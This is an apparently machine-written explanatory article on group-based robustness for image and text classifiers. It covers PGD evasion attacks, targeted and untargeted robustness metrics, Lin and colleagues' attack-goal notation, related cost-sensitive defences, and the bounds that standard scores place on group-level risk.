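# Group-to-group misclassification as a threat model for classifiers

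## Evasion attacks, and what targeted and untargeted tests measure

A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list of classes. Given a photograph of a road sign, it might return "stop", "no entry" or "speed limit 50". An *evasion attack* alters an input to a trained classifier, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it. Researchers have mostly studied attackers who want any wrong label and attackers who want one specific label. Group-to-group misclassification is an intermediate case, in which the attacker wants inputs from one set of classes to be labeled as members of another set, and most other errors are of little use to them.

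*Group-based Robustness* (Lin, Lucas and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker who tampers with speed-limit signs to make cars brake suddenly, so that the vehicles behind run into them. If a car misreads a 120 km/h sign as 100 km/h, it slows only a little, which hardly helps the attacker. Seven labels would serve his purpose: "stop", "no entry" and "no vehicles", which all require an immediate halt, and limits of 20, 30, 50 and 60 km/h, which are at most half the true limit and would make the car brake hard. For a 20 km/h sign, only the three labels that require a halt would work.

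The signs come from GTSRB, a German collection of traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes, so a classifier can misread a 120 km/h sign in 42 ways. Only seven of those wrong labels count as success for this attacker. An untargeted test also counts the other 35, while a targeted test that tries only "stop" misses six labels that would suit him equally well.

### How an attacker alters an input

Most classifiers in this literature are neural networks, which pass an input through layers of arithmetic with many adjustable values, called parameters. The last layer produces a raw score for each class, called a *logit*, and the class with the highest logit becomes the label. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the usual final step, in which a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Softmax preserves the order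 of the scores, so an attacker can work on the logits directly. If a photograph of a 120 km/h sign gives a logit of 9.0 for "120", 8.2 for "100" and 1.5 for "stop", giving "stop" the highest logit probably takes a larger change to the image than the small one needed for "100".

Without a limit on the alteration the exercise would be pointless, since the attacker could paste a picture of a stop sign over the speed limit and the classifier would be right to read "stop". Testers therefore fix a *perturbation budget*, written ε, which is the largest change they allow. They measure the change in one of two common ways:

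- The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value in the image. Digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the range.
- The L2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance: square each change, add the squares and take the root. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If these run from 0 to 1, an L2 budget of 0.5 pays for a shift of about 2.3 steps in all of them, or for a shift of half the full range in just one.

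Lin and colleagues used both budgets, 8/255 and 0.5, for road signs. Neither distance measures exactly what a person would notice, as Carlini and Wagner concede.

Testers also have to decide how much the attacker knows. Under *white-box access*, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, and can calculate how each logit responds to each pixel. Few real attackers know this much. The main reason to assume white-box access is to test a system against the worst case, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

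With white-box access the standard search is *projected gradient descent*, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used for both attack and defence. The method needs a loss, a number that grows as the probability of the correct label y falls. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of that probability. The gradient of the loss gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. One round of the search is then

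xₖ₊₁ = Π [ xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ, y)) ]

where xₖ is the current image, α is a small step size, ∇L is the gradient and Π is the projection back into the budget. Under an L-infinity budget the search runs as follows.

1. Start at the original image or, better, at a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image, leaving the model's parameters as they are.
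3. Keep only the sign of the gradient for each pixel value, and move the value by α in that direction.
4. Project: return any value that has left the budget to the nearest permitted value.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds, then look at the label.

If a pixel has a value of 100 and the budget is 8, the attack can change it to any value from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 105, α is 2 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value moves to 107 and then to 109, and the projection returns it to 108. Under an L2 budget, the projection instead scales down the change to the whole image until its length is within the budget.

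A search of this kind climbs to a nearby peak of the loss and may miss a higher one elsewhere. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of objects). The final losses for each image were close together, with no extreme outliers. The team conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD, but granted that isolated higher peaks might exist. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) are more cautious in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They write that no attack is the strongest against every model, and that a defence can distort the gradients so that PGD fails even though harmful alterations still exist. A robustness score from attacks is therefore an upper bound, which a better search can lower.

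In adversarial training, an attack such as PGD alters inputs while the model trains, and the model learns to give each altered input its correct label. This makes later attacks harder but usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs.

### Any wrong label, or one chosen label

Write C(x) for the label that the classifier gives to input x, y for the correct label, and x′ for an altered version of x within the budget. An *untargeted attack* succeeds if

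C(x′) ≠ y.

A *targeted attack* names a wrong label t in advance and succeeds only if

C(x′) = t.

PGD can be used for both kinds of attack. The untargeted version increases the loss for the correct label, and the targeted version decreases the loss for t. Carlini and Wagner compared seven loss functions for targeted attacks and found that the average alteration was three times as large with the worst function as with the best. The worst was cross-entropy, the most common choice at the time. One of the best used the gap between the highest logit among the other classes and the logit of t, which reaches zero when t ties for the highest logit.

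Scores follow from counting. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, give the formulas explicitly. For N test inputs, accuracy under attack is the share that the classifier still reads correctly after alteration:

accuracy under attack = (number of inputs with C(x′) = y) / N.

Most papers report accuracy under an untargeted attack and call it robustness, or untargeted robustness. Dong and colleagues calculate the attack's success rate using only the inputs that the classifier read correctly before the attack, so the two figures need not add up to 100%. Suppose a model reads 900 of 1,000 signs correctly, and an attack makes it misread 450 of those 900 while the other 100 stay wrong. The attack's success rate is 450 out of 900, or 50%, and accuracy under attack is 450 out of 1,000, or 45%. This difference makes it easy to compare results from different papers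 incorrectly.

Untargeted tests can reveal a difference between models that ordinary accuracy barely shows. Lin and colleagues attacked two face classifiers that recognise 60 public figures, altering only an area shaped like spectacle frames. The conventionally trained model correctly identified 99.80% of unaltered faces but only 9.14% under untargeted attack. The adversarially trained model identified 98.25% of unaltered faces and 45.43% under attack, about five times the conventional model's rate.

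For targeted attacks the success rate is

targeted success rate = (number of inputs with C(x′) = t) / N,

and targeted robustness is the remainder, the share of inputs on which the attack fails to produce t. The result depends on who picks t. Dong and colleagues drew one target for each image at random from all the wrong classes, and Lin and colleagues describe the same practice as the common way to assess targeted robustness.

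Neither score measures how well a model resists the braking attacker. The untargeted score counts a 120 km/h sign read as 100 km/h as a full failure. The random-target score mostly tests labels he cannot use. Only 7 of the 42 possible targets are useful to him for a 120 km/h sign, and only 3 for a 20 km/h sign. Even when the target is useful, the result can mislead. If the target is "stop" and the attack fails, the test counts this as resistance, although an attack aimed at "no entry" might have succeeded.

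### The easiest target and the hardest

Carlini and Wagner recognized in 2016 that results depend on the choice of target, and they reported three versions of every test. For the *average case*, they picked the target at random from the wrong labels. For the other two, they attacked towards every wrong label in turn. The *best case* for the attacker was the label that needed the least change to the input, and the *worst case* was the one that needed the most.

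On MNIST's ten digits, one of their strongest set-ups succeeded every time, with an average L2 change of 1.94 in the best case, 3.47 in the average case and 6.03 in the worst. The model and search method were the same throughout, so the threefold range comes from the choice of target alone.

The best case is closely related to an untargeted attack, since an attacker who accepts any wrong label will take the easiest. Carlini and Wagner describe the untargeted attack as a more efficient but often less accurate way of getting the same result, because it runs one search instead of many and may settle on a label that is not the nearest. For the braking attacker, a tester has to measure how hard it is to reach the easiest of seven labels. For any given sign, that difficulty lies somewhere between those of the easiest and the hardest of all 42 labels, depending on the model. Testing a random sample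 of targets is not always enough. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Carlini and Wagner saved time by trying 100 random targets per image. A sample of that size would on average contain one member of a target set of ten.

### Goal, knowledge and capability

In security research, a *threat model* is a full statement of what an attacker wants and can do. Carlini and colleagues ask for three parts: the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. White-box access describes knowledge, and a budget of 8/255 describes capability. They argue that a claim of robustness without a threat model is either impossible or trivially easy to refute, since nobody has said which attacks would count against it. They admit that small L-infinity and L2 changes match real threats poorly, but defend them as a well-defined minimum because a model that fails there will almost certainly fail under more realistic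 conditions. They also doubt that many real attackers have a financial motive to harm self-driving cars, and that doubt is fair for the braking attacker too.

They recognised that an attacker may care about only some errors. In their example of malware detection, a defender may worry only about malicious programs being classified as benign, while the reverse error may be uninteresting. This is simple to test with two classes. A malicious file has only one possible wrong label, so targeted and untargeted attacks coincide, and the tester need only leave benign files out of the count. With 43 classes of road sign, the tester must specify which signs the attacker alters and, for each sign, which wrong labels serve the attacker. Their checklist tells evaluators to use both targeted and untargeted attacks and to state which they are using, but it does not ask them to list the signs and labels that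 matter.

Lists of attacker goals from the same period are structured similarly. The 2018 survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* distinguishes four goals: lowering the classifier's confidence, causing any misclassification, producing inputs that the classifier assigns to a chosen class, and making the classifier assign one specific input to a chosen class. In the last two, the attacker chooses a single target class.

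The current NIST taxonomy (March 2025) sorts attacks on classifiers first by the kind of damage the attacker seeks. An availability breakdown denies other users timely access to the system, a privacy compromise leaks information about the model or its training data, and an integrity violation makes the system produce predictions that suit the attacker. Evasion is a type of integrity violation. Vassilev and colleagues define integrity violations broadly enough to include the braking attacker, since seven misreadings can suit him as well as one, but they treat evasion more narrowly. An attack is targeted if the attacker selects the class of the altered input, and untargeted if any incorrect class will do. Neither their account of attacker goals nor their account of white-box evasion has a category for a set of acceptable labels, or for an attacker who cares only about inputs from certain classes.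 A tester can describe the braking attack in NIST's terms as an integrity violation by white-box evasion, but must then specify which misreadings count.

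## Stating the attacker's goal as pairs of classes

Lin and colleagues offer a notation for the attacker's goal, which the NIST taxonomy leaves to the tester to specify. They write each misreading as a pair (s, t), where s is the input's true class and t is the label the classifier gives after the attack. For example, a 120 km/h sign read as "stop" is (120, stop). A goal is a list of sets of such pairs, and the attacker wins by achieving any one set on the list.

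The threat model defines a successful attack using an *experiment*, which is how cryptographers define security. An experiment is a short procedure that gives an attacker some material, takes back an answer, and returns 1 if the answer wins and 0 if it does not. The procedure includes the rule for winning, so there can be no dispute afterward about whether the attack succeeded.

### The experiment line by line

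Write Y for the set of all classes, which has 43 members for the German road signs. The experiment has six ingredients:

- The *sampler* G picks a set X of inputs for the attacker to work on.
- The *true labeller* f gives every input its correct class. In practice the labels in the test set play this part.
- The *attacked classifier* C is the model under test. Its answers may be partly random, for example because it adds noise to each image before labelling it.
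- The *closeness test*, close(x, x′), gives 1 if the altered input x′ is near enough to the original x, and 0 if it is not.
- The *goal set* I lists the outcomes that satisfy the attacker.
- The *attacker* A is an algorithm that receives X and alters inputs from it. It has white-box access to the other five ingredients.

The experiment then runs as follows.

1. X ← G()
2. R ← A(X)
3. W ← { (f(x), C(x′)) : (x, x′) ∈ R }
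4. If W ∈ I, and every (x, x′) in R has x ∈ X and close(x, x′) = 1, return 1.
5. Otherwise return 0.

Suppose the sampler draws one photograph of a 120 km/h sign. The attacker returns R, a set of pairs that each match an original with its altered version. Here R contains one pair. Line 3 converts the images in that pair to classes, using the true class of the original, "120", and the classifier's output for the altered version, "50". The result is W = {(120, 50)}, which records what the attack achieved.

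Line 4 makes three checks. W has to be on the list I, and it is, because 50 is less than half of 120. The original has to come from X, which stops the attacker from swapping in an easier photograph. Finally, the alteration has to pass the closeness test, which enforces the perturbation budget for the road signs and confines changes to the spectacle frames for the faces. A tester can therefore switch from one kind of alteration to another by replacing only this test.

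Line 4 does not require x′ to differ from x. If the classifier already classifies an unaltered 120 km/h sign as 50, the attacker can win by returning the photograph unchanged. This seems right for the braking attacker, since the car slows down either way, but it means the score counts the classifier's ordinary mistakes together with the ones an attack causes.

Two definitions complete the scheme:

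advantage(A) = P(the experiment returns 1)

group-based robustness(A) = P(the experiment returns 0) = 1 − advantage(A)

The probability covers the random choices of the sampler, the classifier and the attacker. A tester estimates it from repeated runs. If the attacker wins 230 of 1,000 runs, the estimated advantage is 0.23 and the estimated robustness is 0.77.

The A in brackets means that group-based robustness, as Lin and colleagues define it, is measured for one classifier against one attacker. Like any other score from attacks, it can therefore fall when a cleverer attacker is tried. Cryptographers, by contrast, usually try to prove that every attacker with limited computing power has at most a tiny advantage.

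The sampler matters almost as much. For the sign goal, Lin and colleagues' sampler drew one photograph at a time, uniformly from the speed-limit signs and the signs that end a limit. Suppose an attack succeeds on 30% of these, which gives a robustness of 70%. If the sampler drew from a larger pool in which only a third of the photographs showed such signs, the attacker could do nothing with the other two thirds. The advantage would fall to 10% and the robustness would rise to 90%, although the classifier had not changed. Two group-based scores are therefore comparable only if their samplers match.

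### "Or" between outcomes, "and" within them

Each member of I is itself a set of pairs, called an *acceptable outcome*. If I = {O₁, O₂, O₃}, the attacker wins by achieving O₁, O₂ or O₃. Achieving an outcome requires achieving every pair in it.

The goals of the previous section fit this form with one pair per outcome. The untargeted goal is

I = { {(s, t)} : s ∈ Y, t ∈ Y, t ≠ s }

For the road signs this lists 43 × 42 = 1,806 outcomes. The targeted goal, with t_s as the label chosen for true class s, is

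I = { {(s, t_s)} : s ∈ Y }

This lists 43 outcomes. The inner braces make each of the 1,806 pairs in the untargeted goal a separate way for the attacker to succeed. Without them, all the pairs would form a single outcome, and the attacker would have to cause every possible confusion at once.

Goals between these two extremes need a *source set* S, the classes whose inputs the attacker wants misread, and a *target set* T, the classes that serve him as wrong readings. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a face-recognition system for 50 students and 10 instructors, in which only instructors may open the unreleased answers to an assignment. A student who passes for any instructor gets in. A student who passes for another student gains nothing, and neither does an instructor who passes for anybody. The goal is

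I = { {(s, t)} : s ∈ S, t ∈ T }

with the students as S and the instructors as T. It has 50 × 10 = 500 outcomes, out of 60 × 59 = 3,540 possible confusions between the 60 people.

If the students take different courses, each of them wants to pass for the instructors of his or her own course, and one target set no longer serves for everybody. The target set then depends on the source class, and T becomes T_s:

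I = { {(s, t)} : s ∈ S, t ∈ T_s }

The braking attacker's goal also needs to be stated as pairs of classes. Lin and colleagues list the target sets for signs of 20, 60 and 120 km/h. The sets for the other five speed limits in the German data follow from the attacker's rule that the target must be a sign to halt or a limit at most half the true one.

| True limit (km/h) | Limits at most half as high | Size of T_s, with "stop", "no entry" and "no vehicles" |
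|---|---|---|
| 20 | none | 3 |
| 30 | none | 3 |
| 50 | 20 | 4 |
| 60 | 20, 30 | 5 |
| 70 | 20, 30 | 5 |
| 80 | 20, 30 | 5 |
| 100 | 20, 30, 50 | 6 |
| 120 | 20, 30, 50, 60 | 7 |

The sizes add up to 38. A classifier can misread these eight kinds of sign in 8 × 42 = 336 ways, so about one in nine of the possible misreadings helps the attacker. Signs that end a limit also belong to the attacker's source set, but the rule does not determine their targets, because they leave no limit to halve. A tester has to choose a figure for them and should report it.

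A single target set T for all signs would misstate the attacker's goal. T would contain the three halt signs and the limits of 20, 30, 50 and 60 km/h, so a 20 km/h sign read as 60 would count as a success even though it makes the car speed up. The table also shows that source and target classes can overlap. The 60 km/h sign is a source class in some pairs and a target class in others. Lin and colleagues introduce their metric as resistance to confusions between two mutually exclusive sets of classes, which fits their example of students and instructors but not their road signs. The pair notation handles both examples because it allows a class to appear on both sides.

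Goals for attacks on text classifiers can be stated the same way. Lin and colleagues also used SST-5, a set of sentences with one of five labels from "very negative" to "very positive". One of their attackers wants the classifier to label every sentence as more positive than it is. For a neutral sentence, T_s contains "positive" and "very positive", for a very negative one it contains all four other labels, and for a very positive one it is empty. This gives 10 useful pairs out of 20. Another attacker only wants sentences from the two positive classes to be labeled as one of the other three. A fixed S and T can express this goal, which has 6 pairs.

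### One altered input, or several together

The bank vault is different, because here an outcome holds more than one pair. A vault opens only when a face-recognition system has recognised three different members of staff. In the version that Lin and colleagues draw in their conference slides, there are five burglars, five members of staff and five other people. One acceptable outcome is

{ (burglar 1, staff 2), (burglar 3, staff 4), (burglar 5, staff 1) }

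and the burglars need all three impersonations. Any other three members of staff would do as well, and so would any other three burglars. There are 10 ways to pick three of the five staff, and 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 ways to assign a different burglar to each, so I has 600 outcomes of three pairs each. Extra conditions shorten the list. If one of the five is a manager and the bank insists on a manager's presence, 6 of the 10 trios remain, and with them 360 outcomes.

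A goal can depend on a group in two senses. The sign goal depends on groups of classes, namely a set of signs worth attacking and, for each, a set of useful wrong readings. One altered sign is enough to meet it, so it is an *any-target goal*, and each outcome on its list has exactly one pair. The vault goal also depends on groups of classes, but it needs several misreadings to succeed together. This makes it a *joint goal*, and each of its outcomes has two or more pairs. "Group-based" covers both kinds of goal, so readers need to know which one the tester measured to interpret a group-based score. Most of the scores Lin and colleagues report are for any-target goals, with one image drawn at a time.

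A tester cannot measure success at a joint goal by scoring each input separately. Suppose that at one bank, each of five burglars can pass only for Anna, a member of staff. Every burglar's attack succeeds, so the usual count gives a success rate of 100%, but the vault stays shut. At a second bank, two burglars fail and the other three pass for Anna, Ben and Carla. The success rate is only 60%, but the vault opens. The success rate is misleading because it doesn't record who impersonates whom, and because a joint attack can succeed even if some burglars impersonate nobody.

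Lin and colleagues describe a vault outcome as a surjective function from burglars to staff, which means that each burglar impersonates exactly one person and each person required has an impersonator. This description fits only a system that must see all three faces at once, though Lin and colleagues also tested one that checks faces one at a time. In that system, a burglar can come back in different spectacles and pass for somebody else. An outcome may then pair the same burglar with two or three members of staff, and the number of possible outcomes rises from 600 to 10 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 1,250. A joint goal always needs several altered inputs but may not need several originals, since R can contain the same photograph of a burglar with three different alterations.

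For joint goals, the verbal definition and the formula differ slightly. The verbal definition requires the attacker to achieve every pair in some acceptable outcome, while the formula, W ∈ I, requires W to match an acceptable outcome exactly. If four burglars pass for four members of staff, W has four pairs. No outcome on the list has four, so the experiment returns 0 even though the attack succeeded. The tester can easily fix this by adding the larger outcomes to the list, or by changing line 4 so that W only has to *contain* an acceptable outcome. The attacker can also avoid the problem by leaving the surplus pair out of R, because white-box access to a classifier that is not random lets him know in advance how it will label each altered photograph.

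That last repair makes the experiment less realistic, because an attacker who may leave out surplus successes may also leave out failures. The experiment doesn't penalize failed attempts, even though a few of them set off an alarm in the burglars' story. Lin and colleagues address this separately by counting how many attempts the burglars need.

### What a list of pairs leaves out

Because the set *I* can contain any sets of pairs, it can express every condition that depends only on which pairs the attacker has achieved. Representing anything else about the attack requires adding to the experiment, and some attackers in this literature would require substantial additions.

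The most obvious omission is the number of misclassified inputs. Lin and colleagues suggest that somebody might tamper with signs to cause congestion as well as crashes. One sudden stop can cause a crash, but congestion may take dozens of misread signs. W cannot record this difference because it is a set, which holds each pair only once. An attacker who turns fifty 120 km/h signs into stop signs achieves {(120, stop)}, the same outcome as turning one. Adding pairs to the outcome does not help much, because {(120, stop), (100, stop)} requires two *kinds* of sign, not fifty signs. The vault example avoids this problem only because each person is a separate class, so counting classes is the same as counting people.

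A tester can use the score for single signs to estimate how many signs will be misread on average. If the attacker's advantage is 0.2 and he alters fifty signs, the average is ten. But the chance that thirty are misread on the same day depends on whether the successes tend to occur together, as they might if all the signs have the same design and all the cars use the same classifier. A list of class pairs cannot include that information. To state the congestion goal properly, the tester would have to record how often each pair occurs and set a threshold.

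The experiment returns only 1 or 0, so it also can't distinguish degrees of harm. A car that slows from 120 to 60 counts as much as one that stops completely. A pair of classes doesn't even establish that the car brakes, since other parts of the vehicle may override the classifier. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) lists a model's wrong output separately from sudden braking, which it classes as a result for the whole vehicle. The sign goal of Lin and colleagues covers only the wrong output.

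Another omission is the attacker who must make the same change to every input, since R may contain a different alteration for each one. Someone who prints a single sticker design and puts it on every sign in town needs a *universal perturbation*, which *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) defines as one fixed change that makes a classifier mislabel a large fraction of all inputs. The closeness test examines one original and one altered version at a time, so it cannot check that two signs received the same change. The tester would also need to check that x′ − x is the same throughout R, and deciding whether "a large fraction" of inputs are mislabeled raises the problem of counting again.

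*Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes a universal attack with further requirements. A single change should move one chosen source class into one chosen "sink" class while disturbing the other classes as little as possible, to avoid notice. The pair (source, sink) describes the purpose of this attack but omits the requirements of a single change and secrecy. A tester who wants a cautious estimate can tolerate this omission, because an attacker who can tailor the change to each input does at least as well as one who cannot. A score against the best tailored attack therefore overstates, if anything, the danger from a single change such as a sticker.

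The most awkward gap between the informal account and the formal experiment concerns the input's true class. Lin and colleagues say informally that the altered input must still belong to its original class, f(x′) = s, but the formal experiment never checks this. Line 3 applies the true labeller to the original x, not to x′, so the closeness test has to guarantee that the alteration doesn't change the true class.

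That assumption is fair with a budget of 8/255, because changes that small hardly ever turn a photograph of one road sign into a photograph of another. It can fail with other closeness tests, such as one that allows any change inside a small patch, to imitate stickers. Suppose the attacker covers the "1" on a 120 km/h sign and the classifier outputs "20". The experiment records (120, 20) and returns 1, but any driver would also read "20". The attacker has done harm, and a better classifier would not have prevented it, because this one classified the altered sign correctly.

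Kawamoto (2020), in *An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning*, builds the missing condition into the definition. He notes that after a shift, a rescaling or a rotation, a person may no longer see the original class. In the notation used here, he calls a classifier robust against a target t if, for every altered version x′ within the budget,

P( C(x′) = t | f(x′) = s ) ≤ δ

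where δ is a small tolerated rate of failure. The bar means "given that", so an altered sign that no longer looks like an s drops out of the reckoning. Lin and colleagues could get the same effect by adding f(x′) = f(x) to line 4.

The addition takes one line to write but a good deal of work to apply. A test set supplies the true class of each original, but nobody has labelled the altered versions. Kawamoto points out that no formula can decide whether an image shows a panda, so somebody would have to look at the altered images. For small perturbation budgets, it is reasonable to skip this inspection and trust the closeness test. For stickers and patches, a tester should at least inspect the successful attacks.

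### Earlier work with other goal sets

Lin and colleagues make two claims of novelty that are mistaken for any-target goals. They write that, to their knowledge, no existing evasion attack had used a goal set other than the untargeted and targeted ones, and that they could find no defence designed for any other. Their paper first appeared in June 2023 and went to the NDSS security conference in early 2024.

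The clearest counterexample is almost five years older. In *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, Zhang and Evans (2018) start from the same complaint, that only some misclassifications are useful to an attacker. They mark the harmful pairs in a cost matrix, which gives each source class its own set of harmful targets, the same set as T_s. They count an input as robust if no change within the budget can move it to *any* member of that set, which is exactly the condition for defeating an any-target attacker.

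In one of Zhang and Evans's tasks, which uses CIFAR-10's six animal classes and four vehicle classes, only misclassifying an animal as a vehicle counts as harmful. That gives 6 × 4 = 24 harmful pairs out of 90, in the same pattern as the students and instructors. Another task models a forger who wants the digits on a cheque to be read as larger ones. The forger benefits if a 3 is read as any digit from 4 to 9, or if an 8 is read as a 9. Across all ten digits, this gives 45 harmful pairs out of 90. Here the target set depends on the source class, as it does for the road signs. Zhang and Evans credit Dalvi and colleagues with studying a cost-sensitive adversary in spam filtering in 2004, though for a much simpler kind of classifier.

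That work is a defence, but several attacks had also used such goals. *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers* (2019) studies attackers who know the cost matrix. *CD-UAP* (2020) restricts the set of source classes by seeking a single universal perturbation that fools the classifier on a chosen group of classes but not on the rest. The groups included families of five related classes from CIFAR-100, and the attack worked less well on two families at once than on one.

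Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, counted a misclassification only if it moved an input from one coarse label, such as "vehicle", to another, and they proposed both an attack and a defence. On CIFAR-10, the attacker's goal covers 48 pairs of true and predicted classes, 24 in each direction. In June, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Relaxing Local Robustness*, presented a certified defence that lets the user name sets of classes whose confusion does not matter. In August, Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez (2021), in *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity*, attacked a classifier of 1,010 species using target sets that depend on how far apart two species are in the tree of life.

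The related-work section of Lin and colleagues discusses access control, image noise, privacy and fairness, but omits cost-sensitive and hierarchical robustness. Ma and colleagues also overlooked earlier work, asserting that all prior work had treated every misclassification as equal more than two years after Zhang and Evans had argued against doing so. The most likely explanation is that different groups write about costs, hierarchies, affinity or severity, and a search for one of these terms will not find papers that use the others.

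None of the earlier works named here has a joint goal like the vault's, which requires several different pairs at once. In each of them, a single pair is enough for an acceptable outcome, even where the attacker wants that pair on as many inputs as possible. Lin and colleagues can fairly claim credit for both the joint goal and the common notation. In that notation, the goals in the examples of the animals and vehicles, the forged cheque and the coarse labels are all lists of single pairs, which makes it easy to see that they are the same kind of goal.

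The separate lines of work have been slow to merge. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) came out four months after the first version of Lin and colleagues' paper, but it again uses Zhang and Evans's notation, which gives each source class a set of harmful targets. The December 2024 taxonomy of attacks on autonomous vehicles still divides a model's errors into "error-specific" ones, such as a speed limit of 60 read as 90, and "error-generic" ones, where any misreading is enough.

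## What ordinary robustness scores say about group-level risk

An operator worried about one group of confusions can still learn something from untargeted and targeted scores, because they logically limit what the group-based score can be.

### A floor and a ceiling

For an input x of class s, let L(x) be the set of wrong labels that permitted alterations of x can produce, including the classifier's label for unaltered x if that label is wrong. An ideal attacker always finds an alteration that works if one exists. He therefore succeeds at an untargeted goal if L(x) is not empty, at an any-target goal if L(x) contains a label in T_s, and at a targeted goal if L(x) contains the target label t.

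For any t in T_s, then, every input that falls to the targeted attack also falls to the any-target attack, and every input that falls to the any-target attack also falls to the untargeted one. Robustness is the share of inputs that do not fall, so the order reverses:

untargeted robustness ≤ group-based robustness ≤ lowest targeted robustness over T

All three figures have to come from the same source inputs. When the target set depends on the source class, the ceiling uses the easiest target for each source class and averages over the inputs.

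Suppose two models classify the same 100 photographs of speed-limit signs, and an ideal untargeted attacker can fool each model on 40 of them. The attacker can push 5 of the photographs into the stop group ("stop", "no entry" and "no vehicles") on the first model and 30 on the second. Untargeted robustness is 60% for both models, but group-based robustness is 95% for the first and 70% for the second, where the attacker can reach the stop group six times as often.

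Both models are at least 60% robust to the group attack, but that figure is a poor guide to choosing between them. Untargeted robustness can even rank models in the wrong order. Suppose the untargeted attacker fools a third model on 50 photographs, of which only 5 can be pushed into the stop group. This model has an untargeted robustness of 50% and a group-based robustness of 95%, yet any ordinary leaderboard would place it below the second model. The two bounds determine a ranking only when one model's lower bound is above the other's upper bound.

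The ceiling can be loose as well. Suppose that of the 30 photographs in the second model, 12 can be misclassified only as "stop", 10 only as "no entry" and 8 only as "no vehicles". Targeted robustness is then 88%, 90% and 92%, so even the lowest score is 18 points above the true 70%. If all 30 could be misclassified as any of the three signs, each targeted score would be 70% and the ceiling would be exact.

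Separate targeted scores for every member of T give a second lower bound on robustness. The any-target attacker can succeed on at most the sum of the targeted success rates, here 12% + 10% + 8% = 30% of inputs, so robustness is at least 70%. In the first model, targeted success rates of 2%, 2% and 1% would guarantee at least 95% robustness, well above the 60% from the untargeted test. A tester who has attacked every target can count the group successes directly, so this bound mainly helps people reading someone else's results.

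### Where untargeted attacks land

The looseness of the untargeted floor depends on which wrong labels an attacker can reach. Ma and colleagues studied this by grouping classes into families. Their *hierarchical adversarial example* must receive a different coarse label, look the same as the original to a person, and come from an original that the classifier labels correctly. The last condition is stricter than what Lin and colleagues' security experiment requires.

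The experiments used untargeted PGD with a budget of 8/255 on three models for each dataset: one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training, and one with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the model's outputs for an image and for its altered version. On CIFAR-10, 76–80% of the misclassified images kept the right coarse label, as when a ship was classified as an airplane. On CIFAR-100, which has 20 coarse labels of five classes each, the share was 37–39%.

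Untargeted attacks clearly favour related classes, since a wrong label drawn at random would fall in the same group as the true class only about 47% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 4% on CIFAR-100. The attacks' same-group share on CIFAR-100 is less certain. Accuracies elsewhere in the same paper imply 20–25%, which is still far above chance.

Errors on unaltered images stayed within the same family about as often, 77–84% of the time on CIFAR-10. Ma and colleagues infer that an untargeted attack damages robustness between families no more than no attack does. This is true of the proportion of errors that cross families, but not of their number. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model confused animals with vehicles on 2.5% of unaltered images and on 12.6% after the untargeted attack, about five times as many.

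In *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models*, Bai, Yan and colleagues (2021) attacked a ResNet-18, a common image network, and measured how often CIFAR-10 images of each class were misclassified as each other class. After adversarial training, untargeted attacks often made the network mistake one animal for another, while the success rate for making it mistake vehicles for animals fell almost to zero. This pattern was more distinct than in a network with ordinary training.

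Bai and colleagues also offer a partial explanation. They removed a network's non-linear parts, which leaves each class with one fixed list of pixel weights, and measured the angles between these lists. In adversarially trained networks, the lists for two animals pointed in nearly the same direction, and those for an animal and a vehicle pointed in nearly opposite directions. A change to an image that raises the "dog" score would then tend to raise the "cat" score and lower the "truck" score. The simplified network only roughly approximates the real one, so this result supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

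The error rate for a group can be well above zero even when the rate for each pair is "almost zero". Ma and colleagues' 12.6% of cross-family errors is spread over four or six possible targets per image, so a typical pair accounts for only two or three per cent. More importantly, an untargeted attack doesn't steer the image towards any particular label. It lowers the correct label's score until any other label ranks highest, and for a cat that is usually another animal, whereas an attacker who wants "truck" would steer the image towards that label.

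Ma and colleagues measured the difference on CIFAR-10 by trying every label outside the image's family in turn. Their "split" models use one network to predict the coarse label and others to predict the class within it.

| Model, from Ma and colleagues | Correct label after untargeted attack | Right family after untargeted attack | Robustness to the group attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single, ordinary training | 0.0% | 79.7% | 0.0% |
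| Single, adversarial training | 47.7% | 87.4% | 72.0% |
| Single, TRADES | 48.9% | 88.2% | 79.8% |
| Split, ordinary training | 0.0% | 65.5% | 0.0% |
| Split, adversarial training | 43.8% | 86.4% | 79.5% |
| Split, TRADES | 46.8% | 86.1% | 81.2% |

In the first row, four in five images are still classified in the right family after the untargeted attack, but the group attack moves all of those images out of it. Counting how many images stay in the right family after an untargeted attack therefore cannot replace running the group attack. For the single adversarially trained network, that count overstates robustness by 15 points.

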